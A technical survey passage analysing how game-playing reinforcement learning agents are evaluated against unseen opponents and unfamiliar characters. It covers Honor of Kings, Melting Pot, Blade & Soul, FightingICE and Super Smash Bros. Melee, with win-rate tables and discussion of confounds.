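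The true imbalance is even larger, because the pool includes Luban. If a fifth of the matches are Luban mirror matches, which each side wins half the time, then Luban's win rate x against the other four heroes satisfies

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × x = 77%

so x is about 84%. A player who controls one of those four against Luban wins about 16%.

The clone scored 6% on one axis and 58% on the other, a gap of 52 points. The recorded model's gap was 54 points, so nearly all of the apparent contrast between the axes was already present in the matches the clones learned from. The agent played weaker heroes in the character test and faced weaker opponents in the opponent test.

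The first column also shows that little of the fall from 50% to 6% comes from novelty. The recorded model drops 27 points, from 50% to 23%, when it moves from Luban to the varied pool. Imperfect copying accounts for another 15 points, since the clone trained on varied heroes reaches only 8%. Never having practised with the other heroes accounts for the last 2. On the opponent axis, the corresponding changes are a gain of 27 points, a loss of 18 and a loss of 1. The last change on each axis is about the size of the variation between training runs.

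The 2-point figure needs careful interpretation, however, because the scores are so close to zero. If the clone that trained only on Luban still won 33% of its Luban matches, those matches alone would contribute 6.6 points to its average. That would account for the entire 6%, so the clone would have won almost no matches with the four new heroes. The clone that trained on varied heroes could have won anywhere from about 2% to 10% with them, depending on how well it played Luban. Novelty may therefore have lowered the win rate with these heroes by up to 10 points, but their weakness against Luban had a much larger effect, lowering it from 50% to 16%.

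More data might also have raised the 8%. Both clones learned from 1,000 matches, but the clone with varied heroes had only about 200 for each hero. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of variety for a fixed total amount of data. An agent with 1,000 matches per hero might have outperformed the Luban specialist by a wider margin.

"Hero strength" here means strength when the level-1 model plays the hero. Qu and colleagues graded their models only on Luban, so this model may play Luban better than Gongsunli, and some of the 77% may reflect that difference in skill rather than the heroes themselves. Either kind of imbalance moves results on the two axes in opposite directions, even if the tested agent makes no mistakes.

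Three of the other offline methods gave similar results on the character axis, where training on varied heroes changed their scores by −1 to +3 points. A fourth, TD3+BC, won almost no games in most of the tests. The three methods' gains on the opponent axis were larger, at 3, 9 and 23 points. The 23-point gain came from QMIX+CQL, which treats each part of an action as a separate agent's choice. Its score rose from 42% to 65%, but the 42% had a standard deviation of 22 points across seeds. If anything, unfamiliar opponents hurt some methods more than unfamiliar controlled heroes did, which is the opposite of what the raw scores suggest.

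### Where novelty did matter

The one-against-one result doesn't hold in the three-against-three game, shown in the two right-hand columns of the table. The default team there is weaker than the average team in the pool, which reverses the imbalance. The recorded model won 74% of games when controlling varied teams and 26% when playing against them. A clone trained with varied teams won 57% when controlling them, while one trained with only the default team won 17%. Novelty therefore accounts for 40 points, far more than in the one-against-one game, even though only one in eight possible test teams consists entirely of new heroes.

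On the opponent axis, the clone trained against varied teams scored 9%, compared with 21% for the clone that wasn't. One possible reason is that it learned from recordings of matches that the controlled side usually lost, so it had more losing play to copy. Whatever the cause, training on the test matchups doesn't always give the highest score, so subtracting one score from the other can produce a negative generalisation gap.

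Qu and colleagues also tested generalisation to a new level of opponent while both sides played Luban. In the easier test, the agent trained on recordings of a level-1 model playing opponents of levels 0, 2 and 4, then faced a level-1 opponent. In the harder test, it trained on recordings of a level-5 model playing the same three opponents, then faced a level-5 opponent.

| Method and test opponent | Trained on matches against that level | Trained on matches against levels 0, 2 and 4 |
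|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, level 1 | 33% | 19% |
| QMIX+CQL, level 1 | 31% | 32% |
| Behaviour cloning, level 5 | 13% | 4% |
| QMIX+CQL, level 5 | 20% | 8% |

QMIX+CQL's win rate did not fall when the new opponent's level was between levels in the recordings. Against an opponent stronger than any in the recordings, both methods' win rates, already low, fell by more than half. In the harder recordings, the level-5 model won 90% of the time, so an agent that learned from them had few examples of how to play when losing to a strong opponent.

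### Rereading the Diaochan results

Wei and colleagues give no equivalent of the 23% and 77% for Diaochan, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 90% is due to the difficulty of the new matchup and how much to the policy's failure to generalise. A bar at 40% might mean the policy plays badly against a beatable hero or quite well against a very strong one.

The two heroes with no wins are an exception, because the policy failed both against them and when controlling them. Hero strength can't explain both results. If Peiqinhu were stronger than Diaochan, that could explain why the Diaochan policy never beat the scripted Peiqinhu, but the policy should then have won easily when controlling Peiqinhu against Diaochan. If Peiqinhu were weaker, the losses to it would be hard to explain. A well-written script for Peiqinhu could explain the losses to it, but not the losses when controlling it,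 because the opponent was then the same scripted Diaochan that the policy had beaten 90% of the time. The most likely explanation for at least one of the results is that the policy could not cope with an unfamiliar hero.

Training a specialist for each of the other heroes would answer the same question for them. Researchers could then compare the transferred policy's score in each cell with the specialist's instead of with the original 90%. With 128 processor cores and one graphics card, a self-play Diaochan agent took about six hours to learn to beat the bot. If other heroes take about as long, training specialists for all 20 would take around five days on the same equipment, or less than a day with 2,048 cores.

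### Later work

*Hok_env*, the public code for the Arena, now includes a three-against-three mode. In this mode, a team's result also depends on cooperation, a difficulty that Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid.

For a commercial game, training on many heroes may be more practical than relying on transfer. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes a system by Tencent, the game's owner, that plays full team matches with 40 of the 113 heroes in Honor of Kings. OpenAI Five, which played the similar game Dota 2, supported 17 of 117. A larger pool makes an agent more useful, but it doesn't show how the agent would play heroes outside the pool.

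*MOBA-VL* (2026) plays from screenshots instead of the Arena's prepared numerical inputs. It learned from more than 2,000 minutes of play, including recordings of people and livestreams for which a second model had inferred the players' actions. It has no inputs reserved for particular heroes, so the problem of untrained weights would take a different form, with a new hero appearing as an unfamiliar picture rather than unfamiliar numbers.

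Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games*, used distillation to make an agent small enough for a phone, whereas Wei and colleagues used it to combine five specialists. The student needs less than half a millisecond per frame and wins 40.32% of its matches against the large model it copies. That win rate is against a single opponent, and the same average could come from a student that is slightly weaker with every hero or one that can no longer play a few of them.

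## Changing the opponent: policies the agent has not met

In Honor of Kings Arena, each new opposing hero came with a new script, so either could have caused a loss. To measure the script's effect alone, a tester keeps both characters fixed and changes only the opponent's policy. This requires a pool of held-out policies, and the result depends heavily on where they come from.

### Opponents from other training seeds

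The easiest way to get an opponent the agent has not met is to repeat the same training run with a different random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a test called joint policy correlation in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

They run one experiment D times and change only the seed. Each run trains a pair of agents, player 1 and player 2, which learn separately while playing each other. Afterwards every player 1 policy plays every player 2 policy, which fills a D × D table. Each cell holds the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and everywhere else the agents are strangers. The average proportional loss is

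R = (mean diagonal − mean off-diagonal) / mean diagonal

The main example is laser tag, in which two agents move around a small map with walls. An agent hit twice by the other's beam goes back to a starting point, and the shooter gets one point. On the smallest map, agents averaged 30.44 points against the opponents they had trained with and 20.03 against opponents from other training runs. The proportional loss in reward was R = (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342, or about a third, although every policy was trained with the same algorithm on the same map.

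| Game | Partners | Strangers | R | R after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 | 0.055 |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.625 | 0.082 |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 | 0.150 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 | below 0 |

(For the medium map, the printed averages actually give 0.607 instead of 0.625, and 0.131 instead of 0.082. The pattern is the same either way.)

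In the gathering game, agents can't tag each other and only collect apples, which grow back. An agent can do this well whatever the other one does, so a policy fitted to one partner loses almost nothing with another. In laser tag, an agent can only score if the other is within reach, so it helps to learn where the partner usually goes. Lanctot and colleagues found that the loss grows as the map gets larger and the agents see less of it, presumably because an agent that can't see its partner has to rely more on the partner's habits. R is near zero in gathering because the agents had little reason to adapt to each other, so it isn't evidence that they learned more general policies.

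R also doesn't quite measure competitive skill. Being tagged carries no penalty in this version of laser tag, so the combined reward is the total number of tags. Agents that did not train together might score fewer tags because they aim worse, rarely encounter each other, or are better at getting away.

The last column of the table shows results for agents that trained in levels. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level learns against a changing mixture of policies from the levels up to its own. With ten levels, the loss on the three laser tag maps fell to between 0.055 and 0.150. On the large map, the score with partners fell from 20.15 to 18.72, while the score with strangers rose from 5.71 to 15.90. Five levels did nearly as well on that map, with a loss of 0.156, and three did worse, with a loss of 0.246.

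These unfamiliar opponents all come from training runs that share an algorithm, a network design and a reward, so the test can't reveal a weakness that every run has. The Melee agent that fell off the stage when a player crouched at the edge might well have passed, because there is no reason to expect opponents trained from other seeds to crouch there either.

### Adapting the test to zero-sum games

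In a strictly zero-sum game the two rewards cancel, so every cell of the table is zero and R is zero divided by zero. In an appendix, Lanctot and colleagues give a version of R for each player, based on that player's own reward, which helps when the two sides have different roles. In a symmetric game, though, equally trained players break even on average whether or not they trained together, so R is still roughly zero divided by roughly zero.

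The spread of the off-diagonal cells would be more informative than their mean. Suppose partners each win half their matches, while strangers' win rates range from 10% to 90%. The mean may still be 50%, but results clearly depend on who meets whom. Some of the spread could come from stronger runs, which would have good results along their whole row. The remaining spread depends on the particular pairing.

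Every run can also play the same outside opponent. In Singh's territory game, ten runs of one method won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their matches against a random player, so a single run may represent a method badly. The correlation between a run's self-play win rate and its win rate against the random player was 0.47. Singh takes this to confirm that self-play results have some predictive value, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.2 to 0.85.

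### Bots trained only for testing

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent tests with opponents that its designers train and keep out of everyone else's training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that new tests therefore take little work to create, because new opponents change the task without requiring a new game.

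In Melting Pot, the substrate is the map and its rules, the background population is the held-out bots, and a scenario combines the two. Researchers may train on the substrate as much as they like, by any method, but never on a scenario. The first release had about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250 on over 50 substrates. Most involve mixed motives and several players, but the suite includes a two-player zero-sum game, Running with Scissors. Players walk around collecting rock, paper or scissors items, then challenge each other, and their collected items determine the result.

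To make a bot, a designer decides how it should behave and rewards it for the matching events, such as picking up rock. After training, the designer watches 10 to 30 episodes and rejects bots that don't behave as intended. A bot may also play badly against an agent it didn't train with, and that agent's easy win would look like generalisation. Leibo and colleagues therefore train the rock, paper and scissors bots alongside others that learn from the game's ordinary reward and probably play more like the agents that researchers will later test.

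A loss to one of these bots is easier to interpret than a loss to an agent trained from another seed, because the designers chose each bot's behaviour. An agent that beats the rock bot but loses to the paper bot has a fairly specific problem. However, the pool can't contain a strategy that the designers didn't think of or that their training failed to produce.

Melting Pot counts only the tested agents' reward, so the players' rewards do not cancel out. It then rescales this reward so that the worst agent on a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. These are meant to be an agent that acts at random and a specialist trained directly on the scenario. By this measure, the standard algorithms tested in *Melting Pot 2.0* did little better than random in Running with Scissors.

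The upper reference point can be too low. In five scenarios of the repeated version of Running with Scissors, the first specialist was no better than random, and only a replacement trained with another algorithm did well. When no specialist succeeds, the best agent still gets a 1, even if it performs poorly. Contest results have the same problem. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of entries to a Melting Pot competition, explains that the organisers scaled scores by the range of the *Melting Pot 2.0* baselines, so a score above 1 means only that an entry beat the best baseline.

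### Unseen fighting styles in Blade & Soul

A tester can also vary the opponent's style while keeping the algorithm the same. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) did this for one-against-one duels in the online game Blade & Soul. The aggressive agent lost a little reward for every moment the match went on and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its reward weighted its own health more than the opponent's. A balanced agent was in between. The styles were clearly different, since matches lasted 67 seconds on average for the aggressive agent and 180 seconds, the time limit, for the defensive one.

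For each of three styles, Oh and colleagues trained two agents for the same number of steps. One trained against a shared pool of past agents of all three styles, and the other only against past versions of itself. Each agent then played 7,000 games against the agents of the other two styles that had trained only against themselves. Neither agent had faced these opponents in training, but the one trained against the shared pool had faced their styles.

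| Opponents during training | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three styles | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| Own style only | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% |

Variety added 19 points for the defensive agent, 7.5 for the balanced one and none for the aggressive one. Oh et al. explain that when one side keeps attacking, the other has to fight back whatever its style, so the aggressive agent had much the same experience in both pools. The number of different opponents in a pool is therefore a poor guide to how much variety an agent meets.

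The percentages are weak evidence of how well an agent handles an unseen style. Each opponent was a set of ten snapshots from different points in training, presumably including some weak early ones, so even 56.5% may be a poor result. There is no matching score against training opponents, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated. A stronger agent would also win more against all of these opponents, so the shared pool may have improved general strength as well as familiarity with the styles.

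### Human players

People use strategies that no training run produced, and they can change their approach once they notice a weakness. Oh and colleagues tested their finished agents against five professional players, with both sides using the same class and skills. They delayed the agents' decisions by 230 milliseconds on average to match professionals' reaction times.

The aggressive agent did best against people, although its style had gained nothing from a varied pool. It won 11 of 12 games, while the balanced agent won 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. The researchers learned in interviews that human players often need short breaks between exchanges. The aggressive agent never allowed these, so its record partly reflects the limits of human stamina. Twelve games is also a very small sample, and the agent's true win rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

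Public ranking ladders supply many more games, but even a thousand can leave the result against the strongest opponents uncertain. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,069 rated games against people in an online strategy game. A curve fitted to all of them gives the agent a 68% chance of beating an opponent rated 109 (95% interval 62–74%) and an even chance against one rated 132 (120–151). Fitting only the 488 games against players rated 90 or above lowers the second estimate to 123 and widens its interval to 108–217.

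The intervals also treat the games as independent, although some people played the agent at least ten times. If one regular opponent finds a trick and keeps using it, many of the losses can come from that one trick. On a ladder, the tester doesn't choose the opponents or how they play, so it is hard to tell which kind of play caused a loss.

### Reporting seen and unseen opponents separately

A score against new opponents is easier to interpret alongside a score against the old ones. *Beyond Static Evaluation* reports both scores for three-against-three capture the flag with boats. Its agents are Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, which a language model repeatedly rewrites while a selection process keeps the better versions. Because no policy network is involved, the scores illustrate test design here but aren't evidence about reinforcement learning.

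Each evolved program played 20 games against each of ten opponents. The five seen opponents were the platform's built-in "hard" bot and four handwritten programs, and the five unseen opponents were other handwritten programs. The table compares three evolution systems, each with two language models. Some of the scores against seen opponents are calculated from the overall and unseen averages.

| System and language model | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points |
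|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| FAMOU, Gemini | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek came first against the seen opponents but won barely a third of its games against the unseen ones. FAMOU, the researchers' own system, adds its best programs to the opponents that later versions must beat. It therefore trained against more than the five seen opponents, which probably helps explain its smaller drop. Every system ran for the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more computing.

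Reinforcement learning researchers use the same division. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) compare agents that try to infer what their opponents intend. They test each agent against its training opponents and, separately, against a set that includes none of them. They note that the usual definition in this field allows the two sets to overlap. In a predator-and-prey game and a food-collecting game, all the methods generally did worse against unseen opponents, though the paper shows this only in learning curves and does not give averages. For a football game, it reports results only against seen opponents, because all the opponents follow the same built-in script and there is no natural group to hold out.

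### How similar a held-out opponent can be

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also varied how much their opponents differed, by adding an objective that discouraged similar policies. More variety generally widened the differences between the methods. If the opponents are all similar, a good method and a mediocre one may perform about equally well, and a held-out opponent may play much like those the agent trained against.

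One way to measure the similarity is to test whether the training opponents help to predict the held-out ones. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues did this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) with 43 programs, mostly competition entries by independent programmers. They trained a network on games among 30 randomly chosen programs to predict each player's next move, then tested it on games among the other 13, and repeated this with ten splits. Accuracy fell from 69.1% on the training programs to 55.7% on the held-out ones, while guessing would give about 33%. The network kept over 60% of its advantage over guessing, so the held-out programs had a lot in common with the training ones.

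Some of the programs are directly related. Greenberg, which won the second competition, is an extended version of Iocaine Powder, which won the first. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Holding out whole families of programs would prevent this, but it requires knowing which programs are related.

The seen and unseen capture-the-flag opponents also overlap. One seen program assigns roles by auction and steers around enemies in a vortex pattern. One of the unseen programs also uses an auction, and another uses a vortex. The four seen handwritten programs were the starting material for the evolved ones. Still, ShinkaEvolve's 44-point drop shows that the unseen opponents differ enough to expose overfitting. FAMOU's 61.7% supports a claim about new handwritten programs of a similar kind, but not about people or trained agents.

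A large drop in score against very similar opponents, such as the other seeds in laser tag, is strong evidence that a policy depends on its training partner, but a steady score against them is only weak evidence of general skill. The test is of little use if an agent that had only memorised its training opponents would also pass it. Testers can check this by including such an agent, for example one trained against a single member of the training pool. If it scores as well against the held-out opponents as against the one it trained with, either the held-out opponents are too similar to its training opponent or, as in the gathering game, it hardly matters who the opponent is.

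## Changing the controlled character: when the same buttons do different things

Changing the character an agent controls can change what its actions do, whereas changing only the opponent leaves them working as they did in training. Suppose an agent trained with a hero whose second skill stuns the enemy, and it now controls a hero whose second skill is a dash. If it presses the same button in the same situation, it will dash into the enemy instead of stunning them.

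The Diaochan policy's win rate fell sharply when it controlled new heroes, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the same buttons doing different things for different heroes. This is one of several possible causes, and the details of the interface suggest how to separate them.

### The controls in Honor of Kings

Wei and colleagues use the same action format for every hero. An action has up to three parts:

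- **Button:** one of 11 options, which include moving, a normal attack, up to four skills, healing and returning to base.
- **Direction:** two coordinates with 16 possible values each, with separate coordinates for moving and for aiming a skill.
- **Target:** one of eight options, namely nothing, the hero itself, the enemy hero, any of the four nearest creeps, or the nearest turret.

Because the format never changes, one network can control any hero, though only certain heroes have a fourth skill at all.

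At every step the game also supplies a legal-action mask, which marks the options that are currently possible. The mask removes skills that are still recharging, actions that an enemy's skill is blocking, and anything the hero or its items don't allow. When Wei and colleagues trained a Diaochan agent without the mask, the agent quickly got stuck in a poor strategy.

The mask handles part of the adaptation to a new hero. It stops the agent from pressing a fourth skill that doesn't exist, but not from using a dash as if it were a stun, because the dash is legal. If the training hero has no fourth skill, the mask blocks that button throughout training, so the network never learns when to press it. With a hero that has a fourth skill, the agent might then press the button constantly or never, more or less by chance. A fair comparison therefore needs the same mask for every agent. Testers could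 also include an agent that picks legal actions at random, to measure how many wins come from the mask alone.

### Three causes of failure and how to separate them

To test the effect of the buttons alone, an experimenter can keep Diaochan as the hero and swap two of her skill buttons, changing the mask to match. Her abilities, the opponent and the inputs stay the same, so any fall in the win rate must come from the swap.

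The experimenter can also start with a new hero, freeze the trained network, and train only a small table that translates each button the network chooses into another before it reaches the game. If the win rate recovers to nearly that of a specialist, the old policy still works and only its button mapping was wrong. The table can't make up for an ability that the new hero has no equivalent of, such as a stun.

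Some of the network's inputs may never have varied during training, such as the seven numbers reserved for the hero Luna. To test their effect, the experimenter can run an ordinary Diaochan mirror match but fill Luna's inputs with values recorded from a match with Luna. The match itself is unchanged, so a fall in the win rate must come from the untrained weights on those inputs. The experimenter can also set the same inputs to zero in a real match as Luna. The policy never learned to use them, so it loses nothing without them, and a higher win rate would mean that they had been making the policy play worse.

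Reserved inputs probably can't explain the worst results in the Arena. Wei and colleagues list them for only four heroes, and the two heroes with no wins, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner, are not among them. The list may be incomplete, because its inputs add up to 385 while the paper gives a total of 491. Inputs that all heroes share can also be unfamiliar. For example, the hero's identity has the same value throughout training if both sides always play Diaochan.

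A new character can require different tactics. Wei and colleagues describe assassins as fragile heroes with explosive damage and tanks as durable heroes with average damage. An agent that has learned to trade blows as a tank would soon die doing the same as an assassin, even if it used every button for its proper purpose.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of tactics by altering a familiar hero, for example by halving Diaochan's attack range. The buttons and inputs stay the same, but fighting from a distance works less well. The altered hero is also weaker, so the win rate of an agent trained on the original hero should be compared with that of a specialist trained on the altered version. The difference is how much the agent's outdated tactics reduce its win rate.

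The Arena's game engine is encrypted, which probably rules out this test for outside researchers. They could instead take a new hero, add the translation table and set the untrained inputs to zero. The remaining gap between the policy and a specialist would then be roughly the effect of tactics, but only roughly, because the causes interact. For instance, if the wrong buttons alone bring the win rate down to zero, the other two causes can't lower it further.

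### A fighting game character with hidden data

Ritsumeikan University's *Fighting Game AI Competition*, an annual contest on the research platform FightingICE, came close to the altered-hero test. In 2021, each team could enter one program, which had to be able to play three characters, ZEN, GARNET and LUD. The two sides in a match always used the same character.

A data file sets the properties of each character's moves. According to the organisers' guide, Ritsumeikan University's *DareFightingICE Competition (formerly Fighting Game AI Competition)*, some of the files they released to entrants were unofficial, and they changed these for the final. Ritsumeikan University announced in February 2017 that it would do this with LUD, and in March 2020 that it would use different data for both GARNET and LUD. (The guide gives 2021 as the year when GARNET's data stopped being official, but the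 2020 results page also lists GARNET's data as unrevealed.)

Teams could practise with one version of LUD but had to play a different version, under the same name, in the final. This is an unusually strict way to hold out a character, because nobody could train on the final version even by accident. However, it changes both sides of the match at once, since the opponent also plays the altered LUD.

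*Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 contest, which had ten entries. The winner, ReiwaThunder, combined a search through possible moves with handwritten rules for each character. Tang and colleagues' program came second but beat ReiwaThunder when both played LUD. In a separate league, where programs tried to beat a sample program as fast as possible, it was slower than ReiwaThunder with ZEN and GARNET but not with LUD.

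The runner-up plans its actions instead of relying on a fighting policy trained in advance. For every decision, it uses the game's built-in simulator to test sequences of four actions, while a small network predicts the opponent's replies. The network starts untrained and learns between rounds. If the simulator used the final data, the program could simulate the effects of LUD's altered moves without any training. ReiwaThunder could also search, but its rules for LUD may have fitted the wrong version.

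This explanation also fits an earlier comparison. On the released data, Tang and colleagues' method had beaten ReiwaThunder's predecessor in 89.8% of rounds with GARNET, 89.3% with LUD and 76.4% with ZEN, so it had not been especially strong with LUD. But the evidence comes from a single pair of programs, and nobody reports how ReiwaThunder did against the runner-up on the released version of LUD, so the generalisation gap can't be calculated. The organisers didn't publish the final data, so it is also unclear how much the two versions differed.

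The contest no longer includes this test. ZEN has been its only official character since 2022, and CoG's 2025 *DareFightingICE AI Competition* ranks programs on ZEN alone.

### How long it takes to learn a new Melee character

In Melee, Firoiu and colleagues measured how much training a new character requires. They did not measure how well an agent plays a new character immediately, and report only that their tournament agent, trained solely as Captain Falcon, did much worse with other characters.

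Firoiu and colleagues trained six networks against each other, one per character, and then used them as a fixed set of benchmark opponents. They trained further networks until these broke even on average against the set. Some started from scratch and others from a network that could already play a different character.

| Character to learn | Hours from scratch | Hours from another character | Fastest starting point |
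|---|---|---|---|
| Sheik | 36 | 3–9 | Peach |
| Marth | 40 | 5–11 | Sheik |
| Fox | 31 | 2–8 | Falco |
| Falco | 35 | 2–9 | Fox |
| Peach | 26 | 2–6 | Sheik |
| Captain Falcon | 53 | 9–13 | Sheik |

Fox and Falco are near-copies, and a network trained on Falco needed only 2 hours to learn Fox. But even the least helpful starting character reduced training time by more than 70%, so most of the saving doesn't depend on the two characters being alike. Firoiu and colleagues attribute it to tactics that work for every character, such as staying on the stage, attacking towards the opponent, and dodging or shielding when the opponent attacks.

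The transfer times in the table also give a rough measure of distance between characters. Firoiu and colleagues used them to group the characters, and Fox and Falco formed the tightest pair. A tester could use such distances to choose held-out characters of varying difficulty. But the times also depend on how hard the new character is to learn. Going from Peach to Captain Falcon took 10 hours, while the reverse took 6.

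Some of the time saved may be unrelated to the controlled character. A network that had already played against the benchmark opponents, or similar ones, would have learned how they play, while a network starting from scratch still had to learn this. A better control would be a network trained for just as long with another character but against different opponents. The paper also gives only one time for each pair and does not indicate how much it would vary between runs.

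### One network for several characters

Firoiu and colleagues also tried to train one network on several characters at once, without much success. They observed that the network didn't adapt its strategy to the character and mostly used the few moves that were good for every character. They call this observation anecdotal, and the paper has no figures for it.

If a network has not learned to distinguish characters, training can favour a move that works moderately well with all of them. Suppose one move earns 1 point with Fox but loses 1 with Peach, another does the opposite, and a third earns 0.3 with either. A network that treats both characters alike does best with the third move, because each of the others averages zero. A network that distinguishes them can earn 1 point with either.

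The average win rate won't reveal the problem, since the compromise works to some extent with every character. Testers can instead count how often the agent uses each move with each character. If the counts barely differ between characters, the agent is probably playing them all in the same way. Testers can then compare the shared network with a specialist for each character to measure how much performance is lost.

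In 2017, Firoiu and colleagues solved this by using a separate network for each character. The shared network may simply have been too small, since their networks had only two hidden layers of 128 units.

OpenAI's experiments with OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, suggest that a large network can learn to control many more characters. The developers trained smaller-scale versions with pools of up to 80 heroes and found that early learning was only about 20% slower with 80 than with the usual 17. They measured how much adding heroes slowed training, not how well the agent would play a hero outside the pool. The slowdown might also have grown later in training.

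### Faynt: reinforcement learning as Fox, testing with 26 characters

Each Faynt policy plays all 26 Melee characters with a single network. Janati and colleagues trained two sizes, the 10M and the 75M, named for their approximate parameter counts. After imitating the human replays, both sizes trained further on games won by highly ranked players, and the 10M also learned to copy the 75M's choices. Both then trained by reinforcement learning in Fox mirror matches.

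The imitation stage gave the network practice with every character's buttons and inputs. To help it tell the characters apart, Janati and colleagues gave it a separate set of learned numbers for each combination of character and what that character is doing. So by the time reinforcement learning started, the network should have had little trouble with buttons that do different things for different characters, or with inputs it hadn't been trained on. It was still unclear whether better tactics learned as Fox would carry over to the other 25 characters or make the network play them worse.

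The main opponents were 14 versions of Slippi-AI, an earlier system that Firoiu developed. Each version has a roster of characters that its developers intended it to play. Five versions specialise in Fox or Falco, seven have a roster of twelve characters, and two have a roster of four. Janati and colleagues tested Faynt in three conditions.

| Condition | Faynt plays | Opponent plays | 10M wins | 75M wins |
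|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported mirror | A character on the opponent's roster | The same character | 240 of 244 (98%) | 149 of 244 (61%) |
| Forced mirror | A character off the opponent's roster | The same character | 531 of 534 (99%) | 503 of 534 (94%) |
| Extended roster | A character off the opponent's roster | A character on its roster | 427 of 534 (80%) | 198 of 534 (37%) |

### Why forced mirrors flatter the agent

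Faynt plays the same characters in forced mirrors as in extended-roster games, yet the 75M model won 94% of the forced mirrors and 37% of the extended-roster games. The difference is that in a forced mirror the opponent also has to play a character that isn't on its roster, so a high win rate there may mean only that the opponent plays that character badly.

Against the five specialists, the 75M Faynt model won 27 of 60 games when both sides played the specialist's own character. It won all 250 games when both sides had to play one of the other 25 characters. When Faynt played those 25 characters and the specialist played its own, Faynt won 73 of 250.

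The advantage was smaller against opponents that had some experience with characters outside their rosters. The 75M won 75% of its forced mirrors against the two versions with four-character rosters, which had also learned from recordings of other characters, and 95% against the twelve-character versions.

Combining the results of supported and forced mirrors can therefore be misleading. Janati and colleagues report that both models have winning records against all 14 opponents across the full cast. But the 75M model's 51–11 record against the Falco specialist combines 1–11 in Falco mirrors with 50–0 in forced mirrors. In supported mirrors alone, the 75M model had losing records against six of the 14 opponents.

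The same thing happened before reinforcement learning, when the 10M model had been trained only by imitation. It won 34 of 52 mirror matches against Slippi-AI across all 26 characters. It won 8 of 24 with the twelve characters on the main Slippi-AI policy's roster and 26 of 28 with the rest. Almost all of those 28 matches were forced mirrors.

Extended-roster games are better evidence about Faynt's range because the opponent plays a character that it trained for. But the characters are unequal in strength, as they were in the Luban tests in *Hokoff*. Firoiu and colleagues cite a community ranking that puts Fox first and Falco second among the six characters they used, and all five specialists play one of these two. Faynt would probably lose some of these games even if it played every character equally well, so the 80% and 37% may understate how well its skill transfers. Mirror matches remove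 this imbalance. Supported mirrors also keep the opponent on its roster, but they cover only the characters on that roster.

### What the Fox training added

None of the totals in the table isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because Faynt could already play every character before that training began. Comparing performance before and after the training is more informative. Both of Janati and colleagues' test suites include the same twelve-character Slippi-AI policy, with two supported mirrors for each character.

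| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 75M | 15 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Only two of each set of 24 games were Fox mirrors. Even if the 10M had lost both of those before, it won at most 8 of its 22 games with the other eleven characters, and afterwards it won all 22. Practice as Fox therefore seems to have made it much better with characters that it never played during reinforcement learning. (The earlier games all took place on one stage with Faynt always in the same controller port, while the later ones varied both, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.)

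The network could have improved as Fox while forgetting how to play the other characters, much as the Mortal Kombat agent lost its ability against the built-in player. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving too far from its imitation-trained version, but it applied only in Fox matches, so it didn't directly protect Faynt's skill with other characters. Janati and colleagues also cut the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.003 for the 10M's second training run.

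The 75M model improved by only two games, which could easily be chance. The two models were trained differently and each configuration ran once, so the results don't show that larger networks transfer less. The 10M model had 1,950 steps of reinforcement learning over two runs, the second with self-play only. The 75M model had 980 steps, with half the weight on games against Melee's built-in player.

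### How far the Faynt results go

Because the imitation training covered every character, the results support only the claim that reinforcement learning with one character can improve play with others that the network has already learned to play by imitating people. To test a character the network had never seen, Janati and colleagues would have to remove every replay containing that character and repeat the training from the start.

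Reaction time affects the absolute win rates. The 14 Slippi-AI opponents carry out each action 21 or 24 frames (0.35 or 0.4 seconds) after choosing it, while Faynt has no added delay. Janati and colleagues did not measure how much this helped Faynt. The delay was present in all three conditions, so it can't by itself explain the difference between forced mirrors and extended-roster games, but it could explain part of the 10M's near-perfect record.

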